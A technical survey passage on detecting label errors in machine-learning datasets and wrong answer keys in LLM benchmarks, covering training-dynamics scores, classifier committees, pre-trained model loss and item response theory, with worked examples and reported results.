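A detector can avoid choosing a single epoch by averaging over all of them. Consider a photograph of a dog with the label cat, in a dataset with only these two classes:

| Epoch | Cat score | Dog score | Margin of "cat" | Probability of cat | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
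| Mean | | | −0.33 | 0.42 | 1.18 |

By the third epoch the network has memorised the label, so a detector that used only this epoch would treat the label as correct. The mean margin is still negative, at −0.33, because the network predicted dog in the two earlier epochs.

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) plots each item by the average probability the model gave its label across training epochs and by how much that probability varied. The plot is called a data map. Items whose probability varied little are easy to learn if the average is high and hard to learn if it is low. The researchers suspected that many of the hard-to-learn items had wrong labels.

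They tested this on WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences, each with a blank to fill with one of two words. After flipping 1% of the labels, they retrained their model and fitted a simple classifier to tell flipped items from unflipped ones using only the mean probability. The classifier made no mistakes on a balanced test set, but the test was easy because they had flipped only labels that the model had found easy to learn.

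They then applied this classifier to the original labels. It flagged only 31 items in WinoGrande, but about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels or the classifier's verdicts:

| Dataset | Flagged items that were mislabelled or ambiguous | Unflagged items that were mislabelled or ambiguous |
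|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 67% | 13% |
| SNLI | 76% | 4% |

The paper describes samples of 50 items from each group, but only 31 WinoGrande items were flagged. The results for unflagged items are a larger problem. If 13% of all unflagged WinoGrande items had a problem, there would be more than 5,000 of them, compared with about 20 among the flagged items. This is a rough extrapolation from a small sample, but it suggests that the classifier found a tiny part of the problem items in WinoGrande and perhaps a third of those in SNLI.

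In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) averaged the logit margin instead. The method is called "area under the margin" because, when the scores are plotted over time, the sum of the margins is the area between the curve for the given label and the curve for the highest-scoring other label. The researchers plotted the margins of one correctly labelled image and one mislabelled image during training. The two curves crossed several times, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs.

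Margins have no upper limit, so a single epoch of strong memorisation can outweigh several earlier ones. If the scores in the third epoch were 6.0 and 1.0, the margin would be +5.0 and the mean margin +0.67, so the label would look clean, even though the mean probability of cat would be only 0.45. Pleiss and colleagues reduce this risk by stopping early, at the point where training normally switches to smaller adjustments. Pickler and colleagues average the probabilities first and then compute a margin from the averages, which gives −0.19 in this example, so the label still looks suspicious. This method ranked at or near the top in most of their tests.

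### A cutoff from an artificial class

A mean margin of zero doesn't work as a cutoff for every dataset. When Pleiss and colleagues mislabelled 40% of CIFAR-100, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images also had negative mean margins. They therefore created some labels that were certain to be wrong and used them for comparison.

With *N* items in *c* classes, the method picks *N*/(*c* + 1) items at random and moves them to a new, artificial class. For 45,000 images in ten classes, that is about 4,090 images, so the new class is about as large as the others. These images have nothing in common, so the network can learn their new label only by memorising them one by one, much as it would a random wrong label. The cutoff is the 99th percentile of their mean margins, and the method flags any item outside the artificial class whose mean margin is at or below it. A second run with a different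 random selection checks the items that were in the artificial class the first time. Each run stops about halfway through normal training, so the two together take about as long as training one network.

Pleiss and colleagues first tested the method on labels flipped uniformly at random. Precision and recall were at least 90% at high noise rates but lower at low ones, especially on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They then removed the flagged images and trained a new network. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, this cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% for perfect removal, in which all the mislabelled images and no others are removed. On CIFAR-100, the error fell from 62.5% to 38.7%, slightly below the 39.0% for perfect removal.

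A detector can't find wrong labels better than perfectly, so some of the gain on CIFAR-100 must have another source. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that the method also removed images that were ambiguous or mislabelled in the original dataset. This matters for their tests on datasets without added noise, in which test error was the only measure of success:

| Dataset | Share of training items removed | Test error before | Test error after |
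|---|---|---|---|
| WebVision, 50 classes | 17.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| Clothing photographs, 100,000 images | 16.7% | 35.8% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 19.9% | 49.3% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet | 2.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

Most of the improvements are small, and they don't show how many of the removed labels were wrong. The 13% removed from CIFAR-100 is more than twice the error rate that Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated for its test set, although their estimate was a minimum. The artificial class still seems a better guide than a two-component mixture, which splits the data into two groups even if nearly all the labels are correct. An earlier method based on such a mixture removed 15.5% of CIFAR-10 and raised the test error to 10.0%.

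The artificial class represents random errors, so the cutoff fails when errors are systematic. Suppose 40% of the birds in a ten-class dataset are labelled dog and the rest are labelled correctly. Before memorising anything, an ideal network would give a typical bird probabilities of about 0.55 for bird, 0.36 for dog and 0.09 for the artificial class. The margin here is the logarithm of the ratio of the assigned label's probability to the probability of bird, which is about −0.4 for a bird labelled dog and −1.8 for a bird assigned to the artificial class. A cutoff near −1.8 would miss the birds labelled dog. If the wrong labels were instead spread evenly over the nine other classes, each mislabelled bird would have a margin of about −2.6 and the cutoff would catch it.

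The experimental results match the simple calculation when 40% of the labels in each class of CIFAR-10 are moved to the next class. Removing the flagged images lowered the test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, while the best competing method reached 16.0%. At 20%, the error fell from 23.7% to 10.3%, lower than with any competing method, and recall was high. The calculation would predict many missed wrong labels there too, but the cutoff is the 99th percentile of margins in the artificial class. This is above the typical margin in that class, so wrong labels with somewhat higher margins can still be flagged. Pleiss and colleagues doubt that such extreme systematic noise is common in practice.

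### Correct labels that are slow to learn

All these scores treat slow learning as a sign of a wrong label, but a network can also be slow to learn a correct label on an unusual item. Suppose a correctly labelled cat of a rare breed has margins of −2.0, −1.0 and +2.0 over three epochs. Its mean is −0.33, the same as for the dog labelled cat.

Removing the items with the lowest mean probabilities can do harm. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model only on the third of WinoGrande with the lowest mean probabilities, its accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 73.3% for a random third and 79.7% for the whole dataset.

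Several recent methods try to separate mislabelled items from correctly labelled but difficult ones. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, use entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes. They found that a mislabelled photograph of a mole and a correctly labelled but difficult one had almost identical entropy curves during training. Their score therefore adds an epoch's entropy when the network predicts the given label and subtracts it otherwise. They reuse the artificial class and take its average score as the cutoff. They report better detection than earlier methods on medical images, mostly with artificial errors at rates from 10% to 50%.

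The new score doesn't separate the two examples above, since both the dog and the rare cat get −0.58. Also, if the network is almost certain that a photograph labelled cat shows a dog, the entropy is close to zero, so the epoch hardly counts against the label. Under the margin, the same prediction would be strong evidence of an error.

The rare cat's margin rises in every epoch, while the mislabelled dog's stays at −1.5 and then jumps. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) uses such trends to keep correct labels that a network learns slowly, assuming that most labels in the dataset are correct. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) summarises each medical image's losses by six features instead of a single mean. These include the average loss before and after the main drop.

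*Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) proposes a measure called the wrong event, and reports that it separates wrong labels from correct ones even after the network has memorised both. *Loss Knows Best* (2026) combines the record of training with out-of-sample prediction by saving the network after every epoch and later running all the saved versions on a new video. It looks for frames whose losses suggest a wrong label or a wrong position in the sequence.

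### Pre-trained language models and human errors

A pre-trained language model learns a great deal from unlabelled text before it sees any labels. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) tested whether such a model's loss alone is enough to find errors. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a small model by today's standards, on one part of a dataset and ranked the labels in another part by loss, so the predictions were out-of-sample.

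To get realistic errors in known places, they took datasets with several human labels per item and replaced some final labels with ones from people who had disagreed. Such errors make up 5% of the labels in TweetNLP-5 and SNLI-5. TweetNLP-5 contains tweets labelled by part of speech, and its errors come from individual workers. TweetNLP-M replaces the experts' label with the crowd workers' majority vote wherever the two differ, which makes about 20% of the labels wrong.

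| Dataset | Average precision of a random ranking | Confident learning with a simpler model | Loss of the pre-trained model | Errors found after checking as many items as there are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetNLP-5 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 65% |
| SNLI-5 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 45% |
| TweetNLP-M | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 47% |

The comparison with confident learning is uneven because confident learning used a small network built on word vectors. When Chong and colleagues gave it the averaged predictions of three pre-trained models, it performed within 0.01 of ranking by the loss of the same models on all three datasets. The improvement therefore came from the better models rather than from using loss as the score. Across 13 language models, those with a lower loss on the task were more precise at finding errors.

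Chong and colleagues also looked for real errors in the IMDB and Amazon reviews that Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had searched. They suspected that some crowd workers in the earlier study had answered without reading, so they had the labels flagged in that study checked again with stricter controls. The share of flagged labels confirmed as errors fell from 55% to 41% for IMDB and from 73% to 51% for a sample from Amazon. On these real errors, the pre-trained model's loss again ranked labels better than confident learning with a simpler model, by a wide margin for IMDB and a smaller one for Amazon.

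Human errors were harder to find than artificial ones. Random flips produced high losses that stood out, while the losses on human errors overlapped with those on correct labels. People repeat their mistakes on similar texts, as with the home teams in CoNLL-2003, so a model can learn to predict them even on items it has never seen. Out-of-sample prediction prevents the model from memorising individual items, but it can't prevent the model from learning these repeated mistakes. As the researchers added human errors to the tweets, the model's accuracy seemed to rise when they measured it against the faulty test labels, but it fell when they measured it against the experts' labels.

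### Answers with no fixed set of labels

In instruction tuning, developers train a language model on pairs of an instruction and a suitable answer. The "label" here is the whole answer, and many different answers may be equally good. *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) adapted the scores to this case. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each, so the researchers computed a score for every token in the given answer, combined these into one score for the answer and averaged that over the epochs.

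They compared four ways to do this:

- the mean probability of the tokens
- the perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the whole answer is
- the probability of the least likely token
- a margin between each token and its strongest rival, computed from probabilities instead of raw scores

One answer in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers written by a language model, shows why this is difficult. It gives the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 as 6.4 instead of 6.8. Only a few digits are wrong, so any average over the answer mostly reflects the ordinary words around them. The least likely token might reveal the error, but in a correct answer that token may just be a rare name.

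The DONKII benchmark has three parts. In the part based on the Public Pool of Prompts, the researchers introduced the errors themselves, for example by deleting answers or swapping them between instructions. The errors from Super-Natural Instructions are real ones that reviewers had corrected in a later version, and those from Alpaca are answers that three of the researchers agreed were worse than a similar item from a corrected version. The table gives the average precision of each score with the best of four model sizes:

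| Source of the data | Random ranking | Mean probability | Perplexity | Least likely token | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Pool of Prompts | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Alpaca | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Mean probability was the best score overall, but it beat a random ranking by a large amount only on the artificial errors. The margin, which was useful for images, was close to chance. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best model size for each dataset, which a user who doesn't know where the errors are can't pick. With the second-smallest model for every dataset, mean probability reached 0.82, 0.42 and 0.52. Bigger models were not reliably better, and on the artificial errors the largest was the worst, at 0.66.

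Averaging scores over epochs raised average precision by only 0.01 to 0.04 compared with using the last epoch alone. Averaging over related items helped more. Super-Natural Instructions consists of about 1,600 tasks, and an error often affects most of the items in a task, for example when someone has swapped "yes" and "no" throughout. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues combined the scores of all the items in each task and ranked whole tasks, average precision rose from 0.48 to 0.69.

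## Disagreement among several classifiers in news text corpora

A detector that relies on one classifier will flag correct labels on any kind of item that the classifier handles badly. Committee methods train several different classifiers and flag a label only if enough of them predict a different one. Two well-known corrections of text datasets used committees, one for CoNLL-2003 and one for TACRED, a dataset of relations between people, organisations and places.

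### Majority and consensus filters

Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, described the basic procedure, which uses cross-validation to get out-of-sample predictions from several kinds of classifier. A majority filter flags a label if more than half of the classifiers predict a different one, and a consensus filter flags it only if all of them do.

Suppose five classifiers each reject 10% of correct labels and 80% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent, so one classifier's mistake on an item doesn't change the chance that another makes a mistake on it. There are ten ways to pick three classifiers out of five, so the chance that exactly three reject a given correct label is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%. The chance is 0.045% for exactly four and 0.001% for all five, so the chance that a majority rejects the label is about 0.9%. For a wrong label, the same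 calculation gives 20.5% + 41.0% + 32.8%, or about 94%.

| Detector | Correct labels flagged | Wrong labels flagged | Precision if 200 of 10,000 labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 10% | 80% | 14% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 94% | 69% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% | over 99% |

The majority filter does better than the single classifier on both measures. The consensus filter rarely flags a correct label, but it misses two thirds of the errors.

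These results depend on the classifiers making their mistakes independently. If all five make identical mistakes, they reject the same 10% of correct labels and the same 80% of wrong ones, and both filters flag exactly what one classifier would have flagged. Even partly shared mistakes can add many false alarms. Suppose 5% of correct labels belong to unusual items that all five classifiers misclassify, and each classifier's other false alarms are independent. The majority filter then flags 5.1% of correct labels instead of 0.9%, and adding more classifiers of the same kind can't bring this below 5%.

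Brodley and Friedl tested three classifiers: a decision tree, a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training item. One of their datasets was satellite measurements labelled by land cover, such as grassland or tundra. They added errors by swapping labels between classes that an expert considered easy to confuse. At the lowest noise level, the nearest-neighbour classifier used by itself rejected 18% of the correct labels. If three classifiers with that rate made their mistakes independently, the majority filter would reject 8.6% of the correct labels and the consensus filter 0.6%, but the actual figures were 16% and 6%. The other two classifiers were somewhat less accurate, though not by enough to explain the gap. Some of the shared rejections may have been errors already in the data, which Brodley and Friedl counted as correct labels.

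Overlap in the classifiers' mistakes can also help a consensus filter, because classifiers that tend to succeed on the same items are more likely to all reject a wrong label. The nearest-neighbour classifier rejected 93% of the wrong labels. If three classifiers with that rate made independent mistakes, they would all reject a given wrong label 80% of the time. The actual consensus filter caught 86%.

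Brodley and Friedl then removed the flagged items and trained new classifiers on the rest. When they swapped 20% of the labels in the easily confused classes, the nearest-neighbour classifier was 76.5% accurate without filtering, 82.8% with the consensus filter and 85.0% with the majority filter. They recommend majority filters when data is plentiful and consensus filters when it is scarce and losing correct items matters more.

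When all the classifiers fail on the same examples, filtering can remove most of them, as happened with Brodley and Friedl's dataset of Australian bush fires. The task was to predict from the weather whether a day had a fire and how severe it was. Even when no label errors were added, the majority filter reduced the fire days in the training data from 972 to 49 on average. Brodley and Friedl suspected that the weather data couldn't separate the severity levels, or that the severity ratings were too subjective. The decision tree's test accuracy still rose after filtering, because about 70% of days had no fire and the new tree predicted "no fire" more often.

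### The correction of CoNLL-2003

*Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus* (Reiss, Xu and colleagues, 2020) began as a search for names that all 16 systems in the original 2003 competition had missed. The researchers found that about a third of the examples they looked at had wrong labels. The competition outputs didn't cover the training part of the corpus, so the researchers built their own committee of classifiers to search it.

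They started with BERT, a pre-trained language model that turns each word in its context into a list of 768 numbers. They multiplied these lists by 16 different random matrices to make 16 shorter versions, each with between 32 and 256 numbers per word and each keeping a different part of the information. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on each shorter version and a seventeenth on the full lists.

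The researchers trained this committee on the training part alone and, separately, with ten-fold cross-validation over the whole corpus. Cross-validation required 170 classifiers, but training them took just a few hours on a four-year-old laptop because BERT had to process the text only once.

The team sorted the labels for review by how many classifiers disagreed with the corpus. They began with the unanimous cases and worked down until fewer than 20% of the flagged labels were wrong. They also checked names that the classifiers found but the corpus lacked. One team member examined each list, and a second audited the decisions.

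The committees, including the 2003 systems, flagged 3,182 of the 35,089 labels, and 850 of these (27%) were wrong. While reading the surrounding text, the reviewers found 470 more errors that no committee had flagged, for a total of 1,320, or 3.8% of the labels. The test part had 421 errors, or 7.5% of its labels, which is about as many mistakes as the best models at the time appeared to make.

The 2003 systems and the BERT committee found mostly different errors. About half of the labels that either committee flagged in the development and test parts were flagged by both, but only a quarter of the confirmed errors were. The committees therefore overlapped more in their false alarms than in the real errors they found, so running a second, different committee was worthwhile.

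The researchers then rescored the 16 competition systems and three recent models using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated over the names a model labels. On the corrected test part, every model's F1 fell, by at most 0.013. This is surprising, since the reviewers had concentrated on labels that differed from models' predictions. One likely reason is that the models had learned the corpus's recurring errors from its training part, such as labelling home teams as locations. After retraining on corrected data, the three recent models scored 0.006 to 0.008 higher than they originally had. One competition system drops from eighth to tenth in the results, although Reiss and colleagues say that the ranking of these systems didn't change.

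The correction was far from complete. Rücker and Akbik started from this version and changed another 1,205 labels, or 3.4%. They also added 534 names, counting those whose boundaries they moved. Some of these changes came from revised labeling rules, including the one for national teams, rather than from errors the committees had missed.

### The correction of TACRED

TACRED contains 106,264 sentences with two marked expressions each, such as a person and a city. Crowd workers labelled each sentence with the relation between the two, for example that the person was born in the city. About 80% of the sentences are labelled "no relation", and the rest have one of 41 relations.

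For *TACRED Revisited* (2020), Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig collected predictions from 49 models on TACRED's development and test sets. They selected the roughly 5,000 items on which at least half of the models disagreed with the given label. They also added a control group of up to 20 random items per relation on which at least 39 models agreed with the label.

Two annotators with training in linguistics relabelled each item, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two chose from a list that included the given label and the models' predictions, without knowing which was which. They changed 960 labels in the disputed part of the test set and 1,610 in the disputed part of the development set, about half of each part. In the control groups, they changed 8.9% and 8.1% of the labels. In a typical error, crowd workers had labelled the sentence "Alan Gross was arrested at the Havana airport"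 as saying that Gross lived in Havana.

On the corrected test set, the average F1 of the committee's 49 models rose from 62.1 to 70.1. Reviewers looked mostly at labels that these models disputed, so corrections were much more likely to raise the models' scores than lower them. Two stronger models from outside the committee, SpanBERT and KnowBERT, also improved, by 7.2 and 7.8 points, but they learned from the same training data and may have shared some of the committee's mistakes.

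The control group suggests that many errors remained. If the roughly 13,600 other test labels had the control group's error rate of 8.9%, about 1,200 of them would be wrong, more than the 960 the reviewers corrected. This estimate is probably too high, because nearly all the control items were labeled with one of the 41 relations, while most of the test set is labeled "no relation".

Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, objected that the earlier sample was small and biased, and had crowd workers relabel the whole dataset. The new labels differed from the old ones in 23.9% of sentences, but this is not an error rate, because they had also changed the definitions of several relations. For example, the relation between an organisation and the city of its headquarters now covered any city where the organisation had an office. They also removed nearly 15,000 sentences, most of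 them because a marked expression covered only part of a name.

The effect of the new labels on scores needs the same caution. Stoica and colleagues found that three models gained 14.3 points on average when trained and tested on the new labels. When they excluded the redefined relations and tested models trained on the old labels, the new test labels raised scores by only 2.2 to 3.9 points.

The two corrections also differ in direction. In the full relabelling, 75% of the changes replaced "no relation" with a relation, compared with 36% in the committee's selection. The new definitions explain some of the difference, but the committee's bias probably contributed too. Its models had learned from data in which "no relation" was by far the most common label, and they overused it. Among the reviewed test items, the models' most frequent prediction was wrong 1,017 times, and 646 of those wrong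 predictions were "no relation". Models that share this bias will seldom predict a different label for an item wrongly labelled "no relation", so reviewers are unlikely to see the error.

### Weak or strong classifiers

Reiss and colleagues deliberately chose weak classifiers because, they argued, a model that predicts the corpus labels very accurately will also reproduce the wrong ones. The 2003 systems had proved good at exposing errors, and most had F1 scores between 0.77 and 0.89, so the researchers tuned their own classifiers to roughly that range when training them on the training part. They estimated that further tuning would have raised F1 by about 0.02 but decided against it.

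They supported this choice by comparing parts of the corpus. In the training part, where their classifiers matched the labels more closely, the committees flagged only 4.5% of the labels, compared with 22.6% in the test part. But a larger share of the flagged labels were wrong in the training part (34%, compared with 23% elsewhere). The comparison can't isolate the effect of model strength, because one committee had been trained on the labels it was checking and the 2003 systems didn't cover the training part.

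Other researchers used the strongest models they had. Klie and colleagues cite a 2019 study of sentiment datasets that flagged a label when three state-of-the-art models all disagreed with it. Rücker and Akbik used a single strong model. To keep it from memorising names, they divided the names in the corpus into 20 groups and, for each group, trained the model only on sentences without any of those names, so it had to label them from context and general knowledge of language. Reviewers corrected 521 (51%) of the 1,020 labels flagged in the first round. That is nearly twice the precision of the weak committees, although the corpus had already gone through other corrections and the rules were different.

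The method they adapted is still in use. *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026) describes a new dataset of academic text for which a student examined every such disagreement to decide whether the label or the model was wrong.

Klie and colleagues used their nine datasets to test whether models with better task scores were also better at detecting wrong labels. They compared seven models for classifying texts and four for the other tasks, and ranked them by task score and by detection performance. Kendall's tau, their measure of agreement, is 1 if the two rankings match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

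| Detector | Classifying whole texts | Labelling every word | Labelling names and phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain disagreement with the label | 0.57 | 0.86 | −0.17 |
| Self-confidence | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Confident learning | 0.50 | 0.93 | −0.03 |

In the first two tasks, better models were clearly better at detecting wrong labels. For labelling names and phrases, as in CoNLL-2003, none of the three results differs reliably from zero. With only four models, the test could easily have missed a real relationship in either direction.

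Klie and colleagues did find some support for using weak models. In tasks that label words or phrases, the plain-disagreement detector often found the largest share of errors when it used the model with the lowest recall on the task. That model disagreed with the corpus in many places, so the detector caught more errors but was less precise, and people had more labels to check. A weak model may therefore suit a team that wants to find as many errors as possible and has time to check the extra labels. For most other purposes, the evidence favours a strong model. Chong and colleagues likewise found that language models with a lower loss ranked errors more precisely.

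The same study gives reason to doubt that a committee is worth the trouble. Klie and colleagues compared disagreement with a single model, a majority vote of all their models, and a committee of random projections like the one Reiss and colleagues built. By F1, calculated here over flagged errors, the single model beat both committees on six of the nine datasets and tied with one of them on a seventh. On CoNLL-2003 it scored 0.32, compared with 0.28 for the majority vote and 0.25 for the random projections.

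The last result is surprising because the known errors in CoNLL-2003 came from the correction by Reiss and colleagues, which should favour their kind of committee. The committee did find some errors that most other methods missed, though hardly any method found the inconsistent labels of sports teams. But the comparison also gives the single model an advantage, because Klie and colleagues chose the best type of model for each task after seeing the results, which real users can't do.

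### Shared mistakes among language models

Committees now often consist of large language models. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) cites 2025 work that used them to flag likely label errors, and reports that correcting the labels changed the models' scores. The mistakes of such models are not independent, even though the models come from different companies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models from a public collection of test results. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This share was only about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, but it rose with the models' accuracy. Choosing more accurate models for a committee may therefore make their remaining mistakes more alike.

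The overlap was larger still in a test on Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

Models can share errors even when each is highly confident. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some wrong answers that each gave consistently over repeated trials. The sample was small, with 46 difficult science questions, six of which all four models got wrong.

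Some current methods multiply error rates as if mistakes were independent. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a procedure for labelling historical documents, accepts a label when two separate systems of models and human reviewers agree on it. If each system is wrong 5% of the time, its formula gives at most a 0.25% chance that an error survives. Using different models and reviewers in the two systems makes shared mistakes less likely, but if both systems make the same mistakes on the same items, the chance is still 5%.

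A simple vote also gives weak and strong models equal weight, which is a reason to weight them by ability.

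## Using 114 language models to find wrong answer keys

Item response theory is a statistical method that weights models by ability. It comes from educational testing, where it estimates test takers' skill and the quality of the questions from the same answers. If the best students do worse on a question than the weakest ones, the answer key is probably wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) applied this idea to 114 language models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. They looked for questions on which stronger models agreed with the key less often than weaker ones.

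The given labels here are the answer keys. Three of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and versions of MATH and GSM8K, are multiple-choice tests with four options. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and the other two cover mathematics. The remaining four benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) contain prompts with two or four candidate answers, one of which is labeled the best. Developers use these four to test reward models, which score answers during the training of other language models.

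The committees used to find wrong labels in CoNLL-2003 and TACRED consisted of classifiers trained on those datasets. This method uses existing models and needs only a record of which questions each model got right.

### A curve for every question

Item response theory gives each model a single number, its ability. Each question gets a curve that shows how likely a model of any given ability is to match the key:

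*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × logistic(*a* × (ability − *b*))

The logistic function, logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at *x* = 0. The other four letters describe the question:

- *b* is the difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.
- *a* is the discrimination, which sets how steep the curve is.
- *c* is the floor, the probability that a very weak model matches the key. With four options, guessing gives about 0.25.
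- *d* is the ceiling, the probability that a very strong model matches the key.

Suppose a four-option question has *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *c* = 0.25 and *d* = 1. A model with ability 0 matches the key with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.34, and a model with ability 2 matches it with probability 0.91. If the key is wrong, strong models mostly choose the correct option instead, so the ceiling *d* falls towards 0. A low ceiling can also mean that the question is ambiguous, or too hard even for the strongest models.

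Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021), had already used such curves on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, with answers from 161 systems. They set the floor to zero and allowed negative discrimination, where the curve falls as ability rises. The question with the most negative value asked why demand for rentals had decreased, and its key was that demand for higher-quality housing had increased. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Rodriguez and colleagues found far more annotation errors among questions with negative discrimination than among the rest.

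### Comparing a rising curve with a falling one

Wrong keys can distort the estimates of a model's ability, which depend on how often it matches the keys, so Land and Bikel fitted the curves in two stages. In the first stage, they used only 16,300 questions, chosen because models that did well on the rest of the same subset also tended to match the key. They set the floor to the chance of guessing correctly and the ceiling to 1, and estimated each model's ability on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the second stage, they kept these abilities fixed and fitted a separate curve to each of 19,164 questions, including those left out of the first stage.

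Ranking the questions by their fitted ceiling worked only moderately well. More than 12,000 of them had a ceiling of almost exactly 1, and 151 had one of almost exactly 0, so the ceiling could not rank the questions within either group. The fitting procedure also sometimes produced a poor fit. For example, one question with a wrong key got a ceiling of 0.73, although a falling curve fitted its results better.

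Land and Bikel solved both problems by fitting two more curves to each question, one with the ceiling *d* fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1. Since *a* is always positive here, the first curve can only fall or stay nearly flat, and the second can only rise or stay nearly flat. They measured each fit by its mean log-likelihood, the average log of the probability the curve assigns to each model's actual result. A perfect fit has a value of 0, and worse fits have lower values. The score is the value for *d* = 0 minus the value for *d* = 1, so a positive score means the falling curve fits better.

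Suppose four models have abilities −1, 0, 1 and 2, and only the two weaker ones match the key. With *d* = 0, *c* = 1, *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.5, the curve fits well:

| Ability | Result | Probability of matching the key | Logarithm of the probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Right | 0.998 | −0.002 |
| 0 | Right | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| 1 | Wrong | 0.119 | −0.127 |
| 2 | Wrong | 0.002 | −0.002 |

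The mean is about −0.06. With *d* = 1, the curve can't fall, so the best fit is a flat line at 0.5. Each result then has a log-likelihood of −0.69, so the mean is also −0.69. The score is about 0.63, and the method flags the question. Scores on real questions are lower because the results are less tidy, and the highest among Land and Bikel's published examples is 0.385.

Now suppose that only the strongest of the four models matches the key. A steep rising curve fits these results almost perfectly, while the best curve with *d* = 0 is flat at 0.25 and has a mean of −0.56. The score is therefore about −0.56, which suggests a hard question with a correct key. Under a simple vote, this question would look more suspicious than the previous one, because three models disagree with its key instead of two.

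### How well the score ranked wrong keys

GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, supplied the reference labels for the evaluation. The figures below leave out questions that it considered ambiguous.

| Ranking by | Average precision | Wrong keys among the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling score | 0.843 | 95.0% |
| Disagreement among the ten strongest models | 0.761 | 91.5% |
| Fitted ceiling | 0.703 | 87.0% |
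| Disagreement weighted by ability | 0.620 | 80.5% |
| Disagreement among all models | 0.533 | 73.5% |

Most of the improvement over a simple vote comes from ignoring the weaker models. The curves add a smaller gain, and with them the user doesn't have to decide how many models count as strong. Land and Bikel also report that their score beat a supervised classifier, which reached 0.717, but this is a limited comparison because the classifier's only inputs were the four fitted parameters of each question.

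The score was positive for 874 questions. GPT-5.4 judged about 710 of these (81%) to have a wrong key or no single best answer, as well as about 550 of the other questions (3%). By GPT-5.4's judgments, the method found somewhat more than half of the problem questions.

### Where the wrong keys came from

The most common cause was the rule that the benchmark's developers used to choose the best answer. RM-Bench tests whether reward models prefer style to substance, so its hardest items pair a short correct answer with a long, well-formatted one containing a deliberate mistake. Many of the short answers are too short to be useful. For example, one prompt asks for an explanation of the finite element method, an engineering technique, and the preferred answer is a one-sentence definition. Of the hard chat questions with fitted curves, 32% had a positive score. An older language model chose some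 of RewardBench's preferred answers, including one that tells business travellers that women are expected to lead meetings in Japan.

Other errors came from earlier datasets. One GSM8K question asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key is 150, and the correct answer, 240, isn't among the options. A JudgeBench question about the path of a falling object has a wrong key from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark. Both candidate answers to the question are also wrong.

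Some questions have no single best answer. In one, two options for a point in polar coordinates differ only by a space. In another, a carriage costs $15 for the first paid hour and "twice the cost" for each hour after that, so the total could be $75 or $105. Such questions were more common further down the ranking.

Wrong keys can also favour a model that has learned them. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched 78% of the flagged keys in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers had tuned it to them, but they could not tell which without access to the training data.

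### Mistakes shared by the panel and the judge

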